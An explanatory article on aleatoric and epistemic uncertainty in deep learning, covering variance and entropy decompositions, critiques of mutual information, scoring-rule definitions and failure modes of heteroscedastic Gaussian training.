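# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning, and What Summed Uncertainty Bands Hide

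## Two reasons a prediction can be uncertain

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome varies by chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or because whoever makes the prediction knows too little about how the outcome comes about (epistemic uncertainty). For example, one weather forecaster has decades of records for days like tomorrow, and rain fell on half of them. She puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent and is very sure of that figure. Another forecaster has a new weather station and a handful of comparable days. He puts the chance at 20 per cent, but 10 or 40 would not surprise him. *Reliability Maps* (Kull and Flach, 2014) introduced this example with a single forecaster in both situations, and the survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes it.

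The first forecaster faces almost only aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in the outcome that would remain for a given input even if she knew the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Here the inputs are today's pressure, humidity and so on, and the outcome is rain or no rain. She knows the relation almost exactly but still cannot tell whether it will rain. Her colleague faces the same uncertainty, but he also faces epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which relation between inputs and outcomes is the true one. Aleatoric uncertainty is also called data noise, and epistemic uncertainty is also called model uncertainty.

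Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can lead to the same probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin. They could learn from a dictionary that *kichwa* means head, but they could not look up the result of the next toss.

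### What one network outputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A network predicts either a quantity, such as a distance in metres, which is called regression, or one item from a fixed list, such as a breed of dog, which is called classification.

A plain regression network returns one number for each input. Gal (2016) points out in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that this number approximates the average outcome, so it doesn't show how widely outcomes spread. The network needs only a small change to predict the spread too. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) gave their network two outputs, a mean and a variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean,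 and its square root is the standard deviation. In the standard version, the two outputs define a bell curve of possible outcomes whose width varies with the input. When Kendall and Gal trained networks of this type to estimate depth from single photographs, the predicted variance was high for distant objects, reflective surfaces and edges where one object hides another.

Classification networks output a distribution by design. Their last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as class probabilities.

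So a single trained network can give a distribution over outcomes, but not over models. Training produces one set of weights, and every output, including the variance, is computed as if those weights were correct. Other weights might have fit the training examples equally well but led to different predictions on other inputs, and the output doesn't reflect this. Kendall and Gal make this point about the network that outputs a mean and a variance. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, make the same point about standard regression and classification tools in general.

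The gap is easy to overlook with softmax outputs, because a probability looks like a measure of confidence. Gal imagines a visitor uploading a picture of a cat to a website that identifies dog breeds. The probabilities across the breeds still add up to one, and the model may assign nearly all of the probability to a single breed. In Gal's sketch of a two-class problem, the model assigns an input far from the training data to one class with probability 1, only because it extrapolates the fitted curve beyond the data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a real failure of this sort, in which the image classifier EfficientNet labelled a test photograph "stone wall" with 87.63 per cent certainty.

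### Many networks instead of one

Representing epistemic uncertainty requires a model distribution, which is a probability distribution over the networks that remain plausible after training, or a finite set of networks that approximates one. The textbook method for obtaining it is Bayes' rule, which the second forecaster can apply by hand.

Suppose he has ten comparable days, two of them wet, and considers only three candidate values for the chance of rain: 10, 20 and 40 per cent. Before looking at the records, he gives each candidate a prior weight of one third. If the days are independent, the probability of two wet days in ten is 0.19 when the chance of rain is 10 per cent, 0.30 when it is 20 per cent and 0.12 when it is 40 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior weights are about 31, 49 and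 20 per cent. His forecast is the average of the candidates under these weights, which is 21 per cent.

With data from a hundred days, twenty of them wet, the same calculation puts about 99 per cent of the weight on the middle candidate, and his forecast becomes 20 per cent. His epistemic uncertainty has almost gone, but the forecast has hardly changed, so a listener who hears only that number can't tell that he is now more certain of it. The aleatoric uncertainty remains, because one such day in five will be wet.

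For a neural network, each candidate is a complete setting of the weights. Kendall and Gal start from a prior in which every weight follows a bell curve centred on zero. The posterior gives more probability to weights that fit the training data and were reasonably probable under the prior. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice the model distribution is an approximation, sometimes only a few separately trained networks.

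One draw from the model distribution is one network. Evaluating that network at every input with the same weights gives a complete curve, called a function sample. A plot of several function samples shows several possible relations between input and outcome, each plausible given the data. The weights must stay the same across inputs, because otherwise each point on the line belongs to a different function and the line is not a draw from the distribution over functions. On the web page that presents the thesis, Gal admits to having drawn new weights at every input in earlier plots, which produced jagged lines with peaks in odd places. Drawing new weights at every input still works for estimating the average and variance at each input, and Gal recommends it for that purpose because the estimates are steadier.

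More often, the plot shows a band. At each input, averaging the predicted distributions of outcomes over all the networks in the model distribution gives a single predictive distribution. Its spread is the total predictive uncertainty. In Kendall and Gal's version, its variance is the disagreement among the networks plus the average of their noise estimates. A summed band is a shaded region around the average prediction whose width combines both parts in this way.

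Gal's thesis plots predictions for the record of carbon dioxide measurements at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with shading out to two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Far beyond the end of the record, an ordinary network and a probabilistic model both give unreasonable values, but only the probabilistic model also provides a warning that its value is unreliable. The width of the shading doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is noise and how much is disagreement. A standard deviation of 5 could consist of noise of 4 and disagreement of 3, or noise of 3 and disagreement of 4, because their squares add.

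*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates inference uncertainty, which is about the parameters or the function, from predictive uncertainty, which is about a future observation. The paper concentrates on predictive uncertainty because anyone can check whether a new observation falls inside a predicted interval, whereas the true parameters can't be observed. A summed band describes the observation, while function samples describe the function and are therefore harder to check.

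### Why the cause matters

Someone who must act immediately on a prediction may not need to know why it is uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way in favour of a single overall probability. The argument loses its force when there are other options, such as having a classifier pass a case to a person or letting a research team choose which data to collect next.

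Active learning makes that choice of data by having a person label the examples that should improve the model most. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Nguyen and co-workers in which labelling the examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing examples at random or by a general measure of uncertainty. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help.

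Kendall and Gal tested the effect of more data by training their depth network on a quarter, a half and the whole of Make3D, a collection with 400 training photographs and distances from a laser scanner. The average epistemic variance on the test photographs fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then to 2.78, while the average aleatoric variance barely changed, at 0.506, 0.521 and 0.485. On indoor scenes from a collection not used in training, epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and aleatoric variance was little changed at 0.461. In a second task, labelling the pixels of street scenes, the epistemic measure again fell steadily as the training set grew, but the aleatoric one rose from 0.106 to 0.156 and then dropped to 0.111. All these figures are a network's own estimates on photographs whose true noise is unknown, so they fit the theory but don't prove that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty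 correctly.

Collecting more examples of the same sort does little to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. A safety margin can allow for it. If estimates of the distance to an obstacle scatter by two metres, a car needs at least that much extra room to brake. Better measurement, through a more precise instrument or an additional input, can reduce the uncertainty itself. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second feature is added. Gal declines to call aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" because a more precise instrument does reduce it.

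A team that mistakes noise for ignorance will pay for more data that don't reduce the uncertainty. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may put a margin around a prediction that is wrong by far more than that margin, when another week of data collection would have exposed the error.

### From risk analysis to deep learning

*Aleator* is Latin for a dice player, and *episteme* is Greek for knowledge. Gruber and colleagues trace the two terms to histories of probability, where they distinguished probability as the stable frequency of an event from probability as a degree of belief. Risk analysts adopted the terms for uncertainty in models. In 1996, Hora treated total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, but warned that a clear and unique separation is often impossible.

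The 1996 safety assessment for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear waste repository in New Mexico, had to cover 10,000 years. According to *Characterization of subjective uncertainty in the 1996 performance assessment*, the assessors classified uncertainty about which disruptions might strike the site in that time as aleatoric, and their own uncertainty about what values to use for many of the calculation's inputs as epistemic.

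In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a refined model, and aleatoric if not. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds often occur together. They give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its statistics only from a limited historical record, so their description of the randomness is also subject to epistemic uncertainty. A longer record would improve that description but would not make the wind less random.

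Machine learning adopted the terms in the 2010s. Senge and co-workers used them in 2014 for medical decisions, Gal's thesis brought them into deep learning in 2016, and Kendall and Gal used them in 2017, citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the distinction. Over time, the meaning of epistemic uncertainty narrowed. For Hora, as Gruber and colleagues read him, the missing knowledge could include expert judgement, further variables or the right type of model. Deep-learning researchers tend to assume that a large network can represent the truth, so only the weights are unknown and more training data is the natural way to reduce the uncertainty. The definitions are still disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the usual split a modelling convention, and the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026)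 rejects the most common definition.

Risk analysts kept aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty apart because each calls for a different response. A summed band combines them again, just when someone has to decide what to do with the result. How much can that person tell from an uncertainty plot about what the network has learned?

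## How total uncertainty is divided into two parts

An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, that represents the model distribution. Total uncertainty divides in the same way whether the members are trained separately or sampled from a posterior. Spread is usually measured by variance in regression and by entropy in classification.

### Splitting the variance

At a given input, each member m predicts a mean μₘ and a noise variance σₘ². The combined prediction is the distribution of outcomes y we would get by repeatedly picking a member at random and drawing y from its distribution. Its mean is μ̄, the average of the members' means.

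The distance from y to μ̄ has two pieces: y − μₘ, from the outcome to the member's own mean, and μₘ − μ̄, from there to the overall mean. Squaring their sum gives the two squares plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because outcomes drawn from member m are on average neither above nor below μₘ. The first square averages to σₘ², and the second is the same for every outcome from that member. Averaging over the members then gives:

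total variance = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ̄)²

The law of total variance splits the total variance of a prediction into two parts. The average noise variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. Kendall and Gal used the sum of the two for their depth estimates, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and co-workers with formalising the split in 2018.

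The table applies it to five members at two inputs.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 9.9, 10, 10, 10, 10.1 | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 |
| Noise standard deviation of each member | 2 | 0.2 |
| Average noise variance | 4 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 4 |
| Total variance | 4.004 | 4.04 |

A summed band of two standard deviations runs from 6.00 to 14.00 at A and from 5.98 to 14.02 at B, a difference too small to see on a plot. Yet at A the members agree almost perfectly on a noisy relation, and 99.9 per cent of the variance is noise. At B each member predicts very little noise, but their predicted means differ, and 99 per cent of the variance is disagreement. More training examples near B might show which member is right, while more near A would change little.

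Dividing the sum of the squared distances by five gives the exact variance for these five members. An analyst who treats them as a sample from a larger model distribution would divide by four instead, which raises the disagreement at B from 4 to 5.

### Splitting the entropy

Variance can be calculated only when there are distances between outcomes, and classes such as dog breeds have none. Classification therefore uses entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. Entropy is the sum of each class's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero bits when the outcome is certain, one bit for a fair coin, and 3.32 bits for ten equally likely classes.

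The random draw works as before. Pick a member, then draw a class from its probabilities pₘ. Someone who doesn't know which member was picked faces the average forecast p̄, whose entropy is the total. Someone who does know faces only the entropy of pₘ, and its average over the members is the aleatoric part. The difference is the mutual information between the class and the member:

entropy of p̄ = average entropy of pₘ + mutual information

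The last term measures disagreement because it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member to the average distribution. For one member, this divergence is the average of log₂(pₘ/p̄) over classes drawn from pₘ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when pₘ and p̄ match. The logarithm splits into log₂ pₘ minus log₂ p̄. The first part gives minus the entropy of pₘ, which becomes minus the average entropy when averaged over the members. The second part gives the entropy of p̄, because averaging over the members turns pₘ into p̄. The average divergence is therefore the total entropy minus the average entropy.

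With two ensemble members and two classes, the same average forecast can come with different splits of the total entropy. If both members give the first class a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is one bit. Each member's own entropy is also one bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one member gives the first class a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the average and the total are unchanged, but each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information is one bit. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average and the total are still the same, each member's entropy is 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

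### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept this mathematics but question whether the terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They list properties that they think any measure should have and test the entropy split against them. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest when the learner knows nothing.

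Suppose a coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally plausible. Statisticians often use this uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance. The average chance of heads is one half, so the total entropy is one bit. Averaging the entropy over all possible biases gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits, which leaves 0.279 bits of mutual information. The formula therefore classes almost three quarters of the uncertainty as aleatoric before the first toss.

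Suppose a coin is known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability. Only two biases remain possible, yet the mutual information is one bit, the highest possible value. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses better than it measures ignorance.

The ranking holds for a single toss but reverses over a longer run. One toss of the two-headed or two-tailed coin reveals which it is, whereas one toss of the other coin reveals little about its bias. Over seven tosses, the mutual information between the bias and the sequence of results is 1.03 bits in the uniform case, but still only one bit for the two-headed or two-tailed coin.

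It is also debatable whether a uniform distribution represents ignorance at all. Wimmer and colleagues note that it can't distinguish a learner who knows nothing from one who knows that all biases are equally common, as when the coin comes from a bag with a known mixture. For the learner who knows the mixture, 0.721 bits is a sensible average of real noise, but for the learner who knows nothing it is an average over guesses, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to one bit. Two of Wimmer's co-authors, Sale and Hüllermeier, later adopted a weaker requirement. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), their paper with other colleagues on distance-based measures, requires total uncertainty to be highest for the uniform distribution but does not require this of epistemic uncertainty.

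A further requirement is that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without changing width, which mutual information does not satisfy. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Working out the integrals gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so mutual information does change, but only slightly for this pair. The change is larger when the range moves closer to 0 or 1. For example, a range from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.068 bits.

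An approximation in *Not Just How Much, But Where* helps to explain the shift. Mutual information is roughly half the sum, over classes, of the variance of each class's probability divided by that probability's average, which follows from expanding the entropy around the average forecast. The same disagreement between members therefore adds more to mutual information when a class is rare. Two members that put the chance of a failure at 1 and 5 per cent have about nine times the mutual information of two that put it at 48 and 52 per cent. This may be an advantage for an engineer who must prevent rare failures.

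One of Wimmer and colleagues' original objections appears to be mistaken. They claim that mutual information need not rise when the plausible probabilities spread out around the same average. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), including Wimmer, reject this in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. The total entropy depends only on the average, so it stays fixed. The entropy curve bends downwards, so spreading the probabilities lowers the members' average entropy. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must rise. In the original counterexample, the average moves from 0.7 to 0.5. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) repeat the original claim despite the correction, in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*.

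The aleatoric term can also be wrong, because it averages the members' estimates of noise. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on increasing shares of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 1 per cent of the training images, the average entropy on the test photographs was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mutual information was 0.23. With all the training images, they were 0.05 and 0.07. The test photographs were no clearer the second time, so the drop in average entropy did not reflect a drop in noise. The networks trained on few images spread their probabilities widely because they had learned little, and the formula counted most of that spread as noise.

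Obtaining the members a different way gave nearly the opposite split. On handwritten digits, again with 1 per cent of the training images, the same researchers drew the weights of ten networks from a bell curve around one trained network's weights. The aleatoric term was 0.01 and the epistemic term was 0.77. Using five networks instead of ten reduced the epistemic term to 0.58. One reason is that the mutual information of M equally weighted members can't exceed log₂ M bits, the amount needed to identify one of them. That cap is 2.32 bits for five members, well below the 3.32 bits that ten classes allow.

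Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that total uncertainty should equal the sum of its parts. They argue that before any data arrive, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even for a fair coin. They suggest that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

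### Variance for classes

One reply is to return to variance, as Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) do in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and code the answer as 1 or 0. If a member gives the class a probability θ, the noise variance is θ(1 − θ). The law of total variance splits the total into the average of θ(1 − θ) and the variance of θ across members. Summing over the classes gives a figure for the whole prediction.

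The table compares the two splits for a single class. The total is one bit, or a variance of 0.25, in every row.

| Plausible probabilities of the class | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Average noise variance | Variance of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

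Shifting the range of plausible probabilities doesn't change its variance, so this measure meets the shift requirement. But it doesn't fix the ranking of the coins. The uniform case still scores a third of what the two-headed or two-tailed coin scores, and most of its total uncertainty still counts as noise. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that variance also fails the ignorance requirement, which they call hard to satisfy and controversial.

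Splitting uncertainty by class can suggest which classes need more labelled examples. In a scan of a patient with several tumours, an ensemble had little aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty about melanoma, but a lot of both about lung cancer and lymphoma. Sale and colleagues point out that a doctor could then label more examples of only those two diseases, whereas a single overall figure would not show that melanoma could be left out. They give only this one illustration and did not test whether the extra labels would help.

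The choice of measure hardly mattered in their general tests. They trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for handwritten digits. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen clothing picture 89.5 per cent of the time with mutual information and 88.2 per cent with variance. For networks trained on CIFAR10 and shown photographs of house numbers, the figures were 76.0 and 76.1 per cent. These tests show whether a measure ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, but not whether its values are the right size.

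Another option is to compare each member with every other member instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg compare these pairwise divergences with the entropy split. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from one member to another is 2.54 bits when they predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and infinite when they predict 1 and 0. The measure therefore has no upper limit, but it and the average entropy no longer add up to the total uncertainty.

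### Choosing a loss first

A more general reply starts from the penalty that a forecaster pays for a bad forecast. A scoring rule sets this penalty from the forecast and the actual outcome. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they really believe. Sale and colleagues define all three uncertainties from such a rule:

- Total uncertainty is the lowest expected penalty for someone who knows only the model distribution.
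- Aleatoric uncertainty is the expected penalty for someone who also learns which model is true.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, the penalty that this knowledge would save.

In the earlier example, the two members predict 0.9 and 0.1. If we don't know which is right, the best forecast is 0.5. The logarithmic penalty is minus log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the expected penalty for this forecast is one bit. Knowing the right member reduces it to 0.469 bits, a drop of 0.531. The expected squared-error penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16. These are the entropy and variance splits from the table.

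Under this definition, the two parts add up to the total by construction, which resolves the objection to addition. The 0.279 bits for the uniform coin also make sense, as the improvement in forecasting the next toss that would come from learning the coin's bias. But the definition measures how much ignorance worsens the forecast of a single outcome, which is not what Wimmer and colleagues asked about. That effect may be small even when the forecaster is very ignorant.

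Each proper scoring rule defines its own measure of disagreement. The negative of the lowest expected penalty, plotted over the possible forecasts, is a curve that bends upwards, so it never falls below its tangent lines. The gap at the true probability between the curve and its tangent at the forecast is called a Bregman divergence. It equals the extra expected penalty for using that forecast instead of the true probability. The logarithmic penalty gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and squared error gives the squared distance. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this link between penalties and divergences to fit the measure to the task. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) also covers numerical outcomes, through rules such as the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole predicted distribution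 with the observed number.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, go further and argue that uncertainty measures need no axioms, because they follow from the choice of loss and model. In their derivation, the expected loss has a third term, the bias, which is the divergence between the ensemble's average prediction and the truth. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes related decompositions that also have a bias term. Nobody can compute this term from the ensemble alone, and neither the variance split nor the entropy split contains it. If the true mean at input A were 13 instead of 10, the squared bias would be 9, more than twice the total variance of 4.004, but the members would still agree and the plot would look the same.

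What a term means also depends on how people will use the ensemble. Someone who plans to pick one member and discard the rest faces a risk from the members' disagreement, and can reasonably call that disagreement epistemic. Alamri and colleagues show that if the whole ensemble serves as one predictor, the same quantity becomes part of that predictor's entropy, which researchers conventionally read as aleatoric. The disagreement, which ensemble designers call diversity, can even be an advantage, because averaging can cancel some of the members' errors when those errors differ.

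### Disagreement about several modes

In regression, the variance split compares only the members' means, and members' predictions can have the same mean but differ in almost every other way. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) studies this problem for outcomes that cluster around several separate values, called modes.

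Suppose two members predict how long a ferry crossing will take. One puts half its probability very close to 8 minutes and half very close to 12. The other puts three quarters very close to 10 minutes and one eighth each very close to 6 and 14. Both predictions have a mean of 10 and a variance of about 4. The variance of the means is zero, so the split attributes all the uncertainty to noise, much as at input A. But a single crossing would show which member is right, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two members.

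The members can only disagree in this way if their outputs can describe several modes. A network that outputs one mean and one variance has to cover both 8 and 12 minutes with a single wide bell curve. Guilhoto and colleagues use networks that output several weighted bell curves. No exact formula exists for the entropy of such a mixture, so they take a lower bound on the entropy of the combined forecast and subtract an upper bound on each member's entropy. The result is a lower bound on the mutual information. On three test problems with several modes, choosing new training data by this bound worked at least as well as choosing it by variance, at random, or by two other established methods.

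Entropy is harder to interpret for continuous quantities than for classes because it can be negative and depends on the unit of measurement. At input B, each member's bell curve has an entropy of −0.27 bits, which has no obvious meaning as an amount of noise. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres would add 6.64 bits. Mutual information is never negative and doesn't depend on the unit, so it can still measure disagreement.

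However, the mutual information doesn't measure how far apart the members are. At B, their bell curves barely overlap, so it is already about 2.3 bits, close to the cap for five members. If the means were 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 instead, their variance would rise from 4 to 50, but the mutual information would still be about 2.3 bits.

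## Estimating the noise in the data

The variance split requires a noise variance from every ensemble member at every input, but training data rarely include noise variances. Each input usually comes with a single outcome, so a network can only estimate the noise from the distance between the outcomes and its own predicted mean. Errors in that mean therefore make the noise estimate wrong as well.

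### Training a mean and a variance together

Nix and Weigend proposed a network with a mean output and a variance output in 1994. Researchers usually train it by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, a procedure that Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, call the de facto standard. This loss is high when the predicted bell curve gives the actual outcome a low probability density. For a predicted mean μ, a predicted variance σ² and an outcome y, it is, apart from a constant:

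loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises errors in the mean, but less when the predicted variance is large. The first term stops the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. Suppose an outcome lies 2 units from the predicted mean. With natural logarithms, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19 and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, which is 4 here. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the loss by 40 per cent without improving the mean.

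Training works by gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as an output changes. Each update moves the outputs in the direction that lowers the loss. The two gradients are:

- for the mean, (μ − y) / σ²
- for the variance, (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

Over many similar inputs, the variance gradient averages to zero when the predicted variance σ² equals the average squared error. If the predicted mean is correct, the average squared error is the true noise variance.

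The gradient with respect to the predicted mean is the error divided by the predicted variance, so points with a large predicted variance have little effect on the mean. This is sensible when the variance is real noise, because a noisy measurement should count for less than a precise one. Kendall and Gal regarded it as an advantage for that reason. But the predicted variance is also large wherever the mean fits badly, and there the division shrinks the gradient that would correct the mean.

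The loss can also lead a network to underestimate the noise. If the mean passes exactly through a training point, the second term is zero and the first falls without limit as the variance approaches zero. A flexible network that passes through every training point can then estimate almost no noise in very noisy data. Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the loss has no finite point at which both gradients are zero. Repeated measurements at the same input would prevent the collapse, because one mean can't match several different outcomes. Without them, practitioners rely on penalties against overly complicated fits. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) models the mean and the inverse variance with separate, very flexible networks and shows how the fit depends on the strength of these penalties.

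### How a poor fit passes for noise

Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with little noise (standard deviation 0.01). A network trained on squared error alone fit the curve in about 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss had still not fit it after 10 million. The second network followed the wave in one part of the range and missed it in the rest, where it predicted a wide band of noise. Changing the optimiser or the network's design made little difference.

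The network began by fitting roughly the best straight line and raising its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line balanced each other, so nothing pushed the line to bend. Random differences between batches of training points eventually let it bend in one place. The errors there shrank, and the predicted variance shrank with them. Dividing by that small variance made the gradients from the well-fitted region much larger than those from everywhere else.

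Where the line is still flat, the average squared error is about 0.08, which is half the square of the amplitude and 800 times the true noise variance of 0.0001. A typical point there has an error of 0.28 and a gradient of 0.28 divided by 0.08, or about 3.5. A typical point in the well-fitted region has an error of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.01 divided by 0.0001, or 100, which is almost thirty times as large.

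The effect is the same as leaving the badly fitted points out of most training batches. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the effective chance of drawing one fell from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. They saw a similar pattern when a network predicted how a pushed object would slide. Trained with the Gaussian loss, the network fitted the easy cases very precisely and assigned a high variance to a long tail of difficult ones. These were the physical interactions that mattered most for the task.

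### A straight line through a sine wave

Seitzer's network could represent the curve, so better training would fix the misfit. If a model can't represent the curve, the misfit will remain no matter how well the model is trained.

If we fit a straight line with a constant noise variance to ten full periods of a noiseless sine wave of amplitude 1, the best line is almost flat and close to zero. The error at each point is therefore close to the value of the sine wave there. Sine squared averages 0.5 over full periods, so the average squared error is about 0.5 (0.497 for the best line). As *Variational Variance* (2020) explains, the likelihood is highest when a constant noise variance equals the average squared error. The fitted noise variance is therefore about 0.5, even though the data contain no noise.

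Letting the variance output change with the input doesn't solve the problem. Yi and Bessa show that the expected squared distance between a new outcome and a fixed predicted mean is the true noise variance plus the squared error of that mean. A perfect variance output would therefore rise to 1 at each crest and trough and drop to 0 where the wave crosses the line, and its average would still be 0.5.

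The usual checks don't reveal the mistake. A band of two standard deviations runs from about −1.41 to 1.41 and contains every data point. Separately fitted straight lines would nearly coincide, so an ensemble of them would show almost no epistemic uncertainty, and the whole variance of 0.5 would count as aleatoric. More data would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Plotting the errors against the input would reveal the wave, but nobody can make such a plot with hundreds of input variables.

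### Remedies that change the loss

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by σ raised to the power 2β, where the user chooses β from 0 to 1. Training treats this factor as a constant (a stop-gradient), so the network can't lower its loss by changing it. The gradient with respect to the predicted mean becomes the error divided by σ to the power 2 − 2β. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary Gaussian loss, and setting it to 1 gives the same gradient for the mean as squared error. The table shows the results for the two typical points on the sine wave.

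| Setting | Gradient at the badly fitted point | Gradient at the well-fitted point |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 3.5 | 100 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

With β at 0.5, networks learned the sine wave without difficulty. In the sliding task, the typical error fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as the 0.0068 from training with squared error. The test log-likelihood, which is the average log probability density that a model gives to new outcomes, rose from 7.97 to 9.28 (higher is better).

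The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On all twelve standard regression datasets, squared error gave the most accurate mean or one statistically indistinguishable from it. The Gaussian loss did so on five and β = 0.5 on seven. Compared with the Gaussian loss, β = 0.5 halved the error on the Energy dataset, from 2.25 to 1.12, but raised it on Yacht from 1.22 to 2.35. On depth estimation from photographs, the error improved slightly, from 0.385 to 0.379, while the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with 0.5 and say that no single loss suits every task, because a high variance may mean real outliers or merely difficult cases. Changing β also can't help the straight line, whose estimated noise variance would be 0.5 at any setting.

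Setting β to 1 doesn't guarantee that the mean will be as accurate as one trained with squared error, because the two outputs usually share most of the network and the variance gradient still changes the shared part. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn et al., 2023) uses stop-gradients to prevent this. The mean learns as it would under squared error, and the variance output adapts to the result. The paper proves that the mean is then as accurate as it would be in an equally flexible network with no variance output.

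Another remedy keeps the Gaussian likelihood and changes what the network outputs. A Gaussian has two natural parameters, η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), which determine its mean and variance. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues proposed having deep networks output these parameters in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*. In the version that *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) uses, the second output passes through an exponential function so that η₂ is always negative and the variance always positive. The gradient of the loss is μ − y for η₁ and μ² + σ² − y² for η₂. Neither is divided by the variance, so a large variance no longer shrinks the correction.

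However, the mean now depends on both outputs, so an error in η₂ shifts it. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* compared three losses on a physics problem, and the natural-parameter loss gave the least accurate mean on data without noise.

In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), the ordinary Gaussian loss did best, ahead even of squared error, which also suggests that the failure on the sine wave is not universal.

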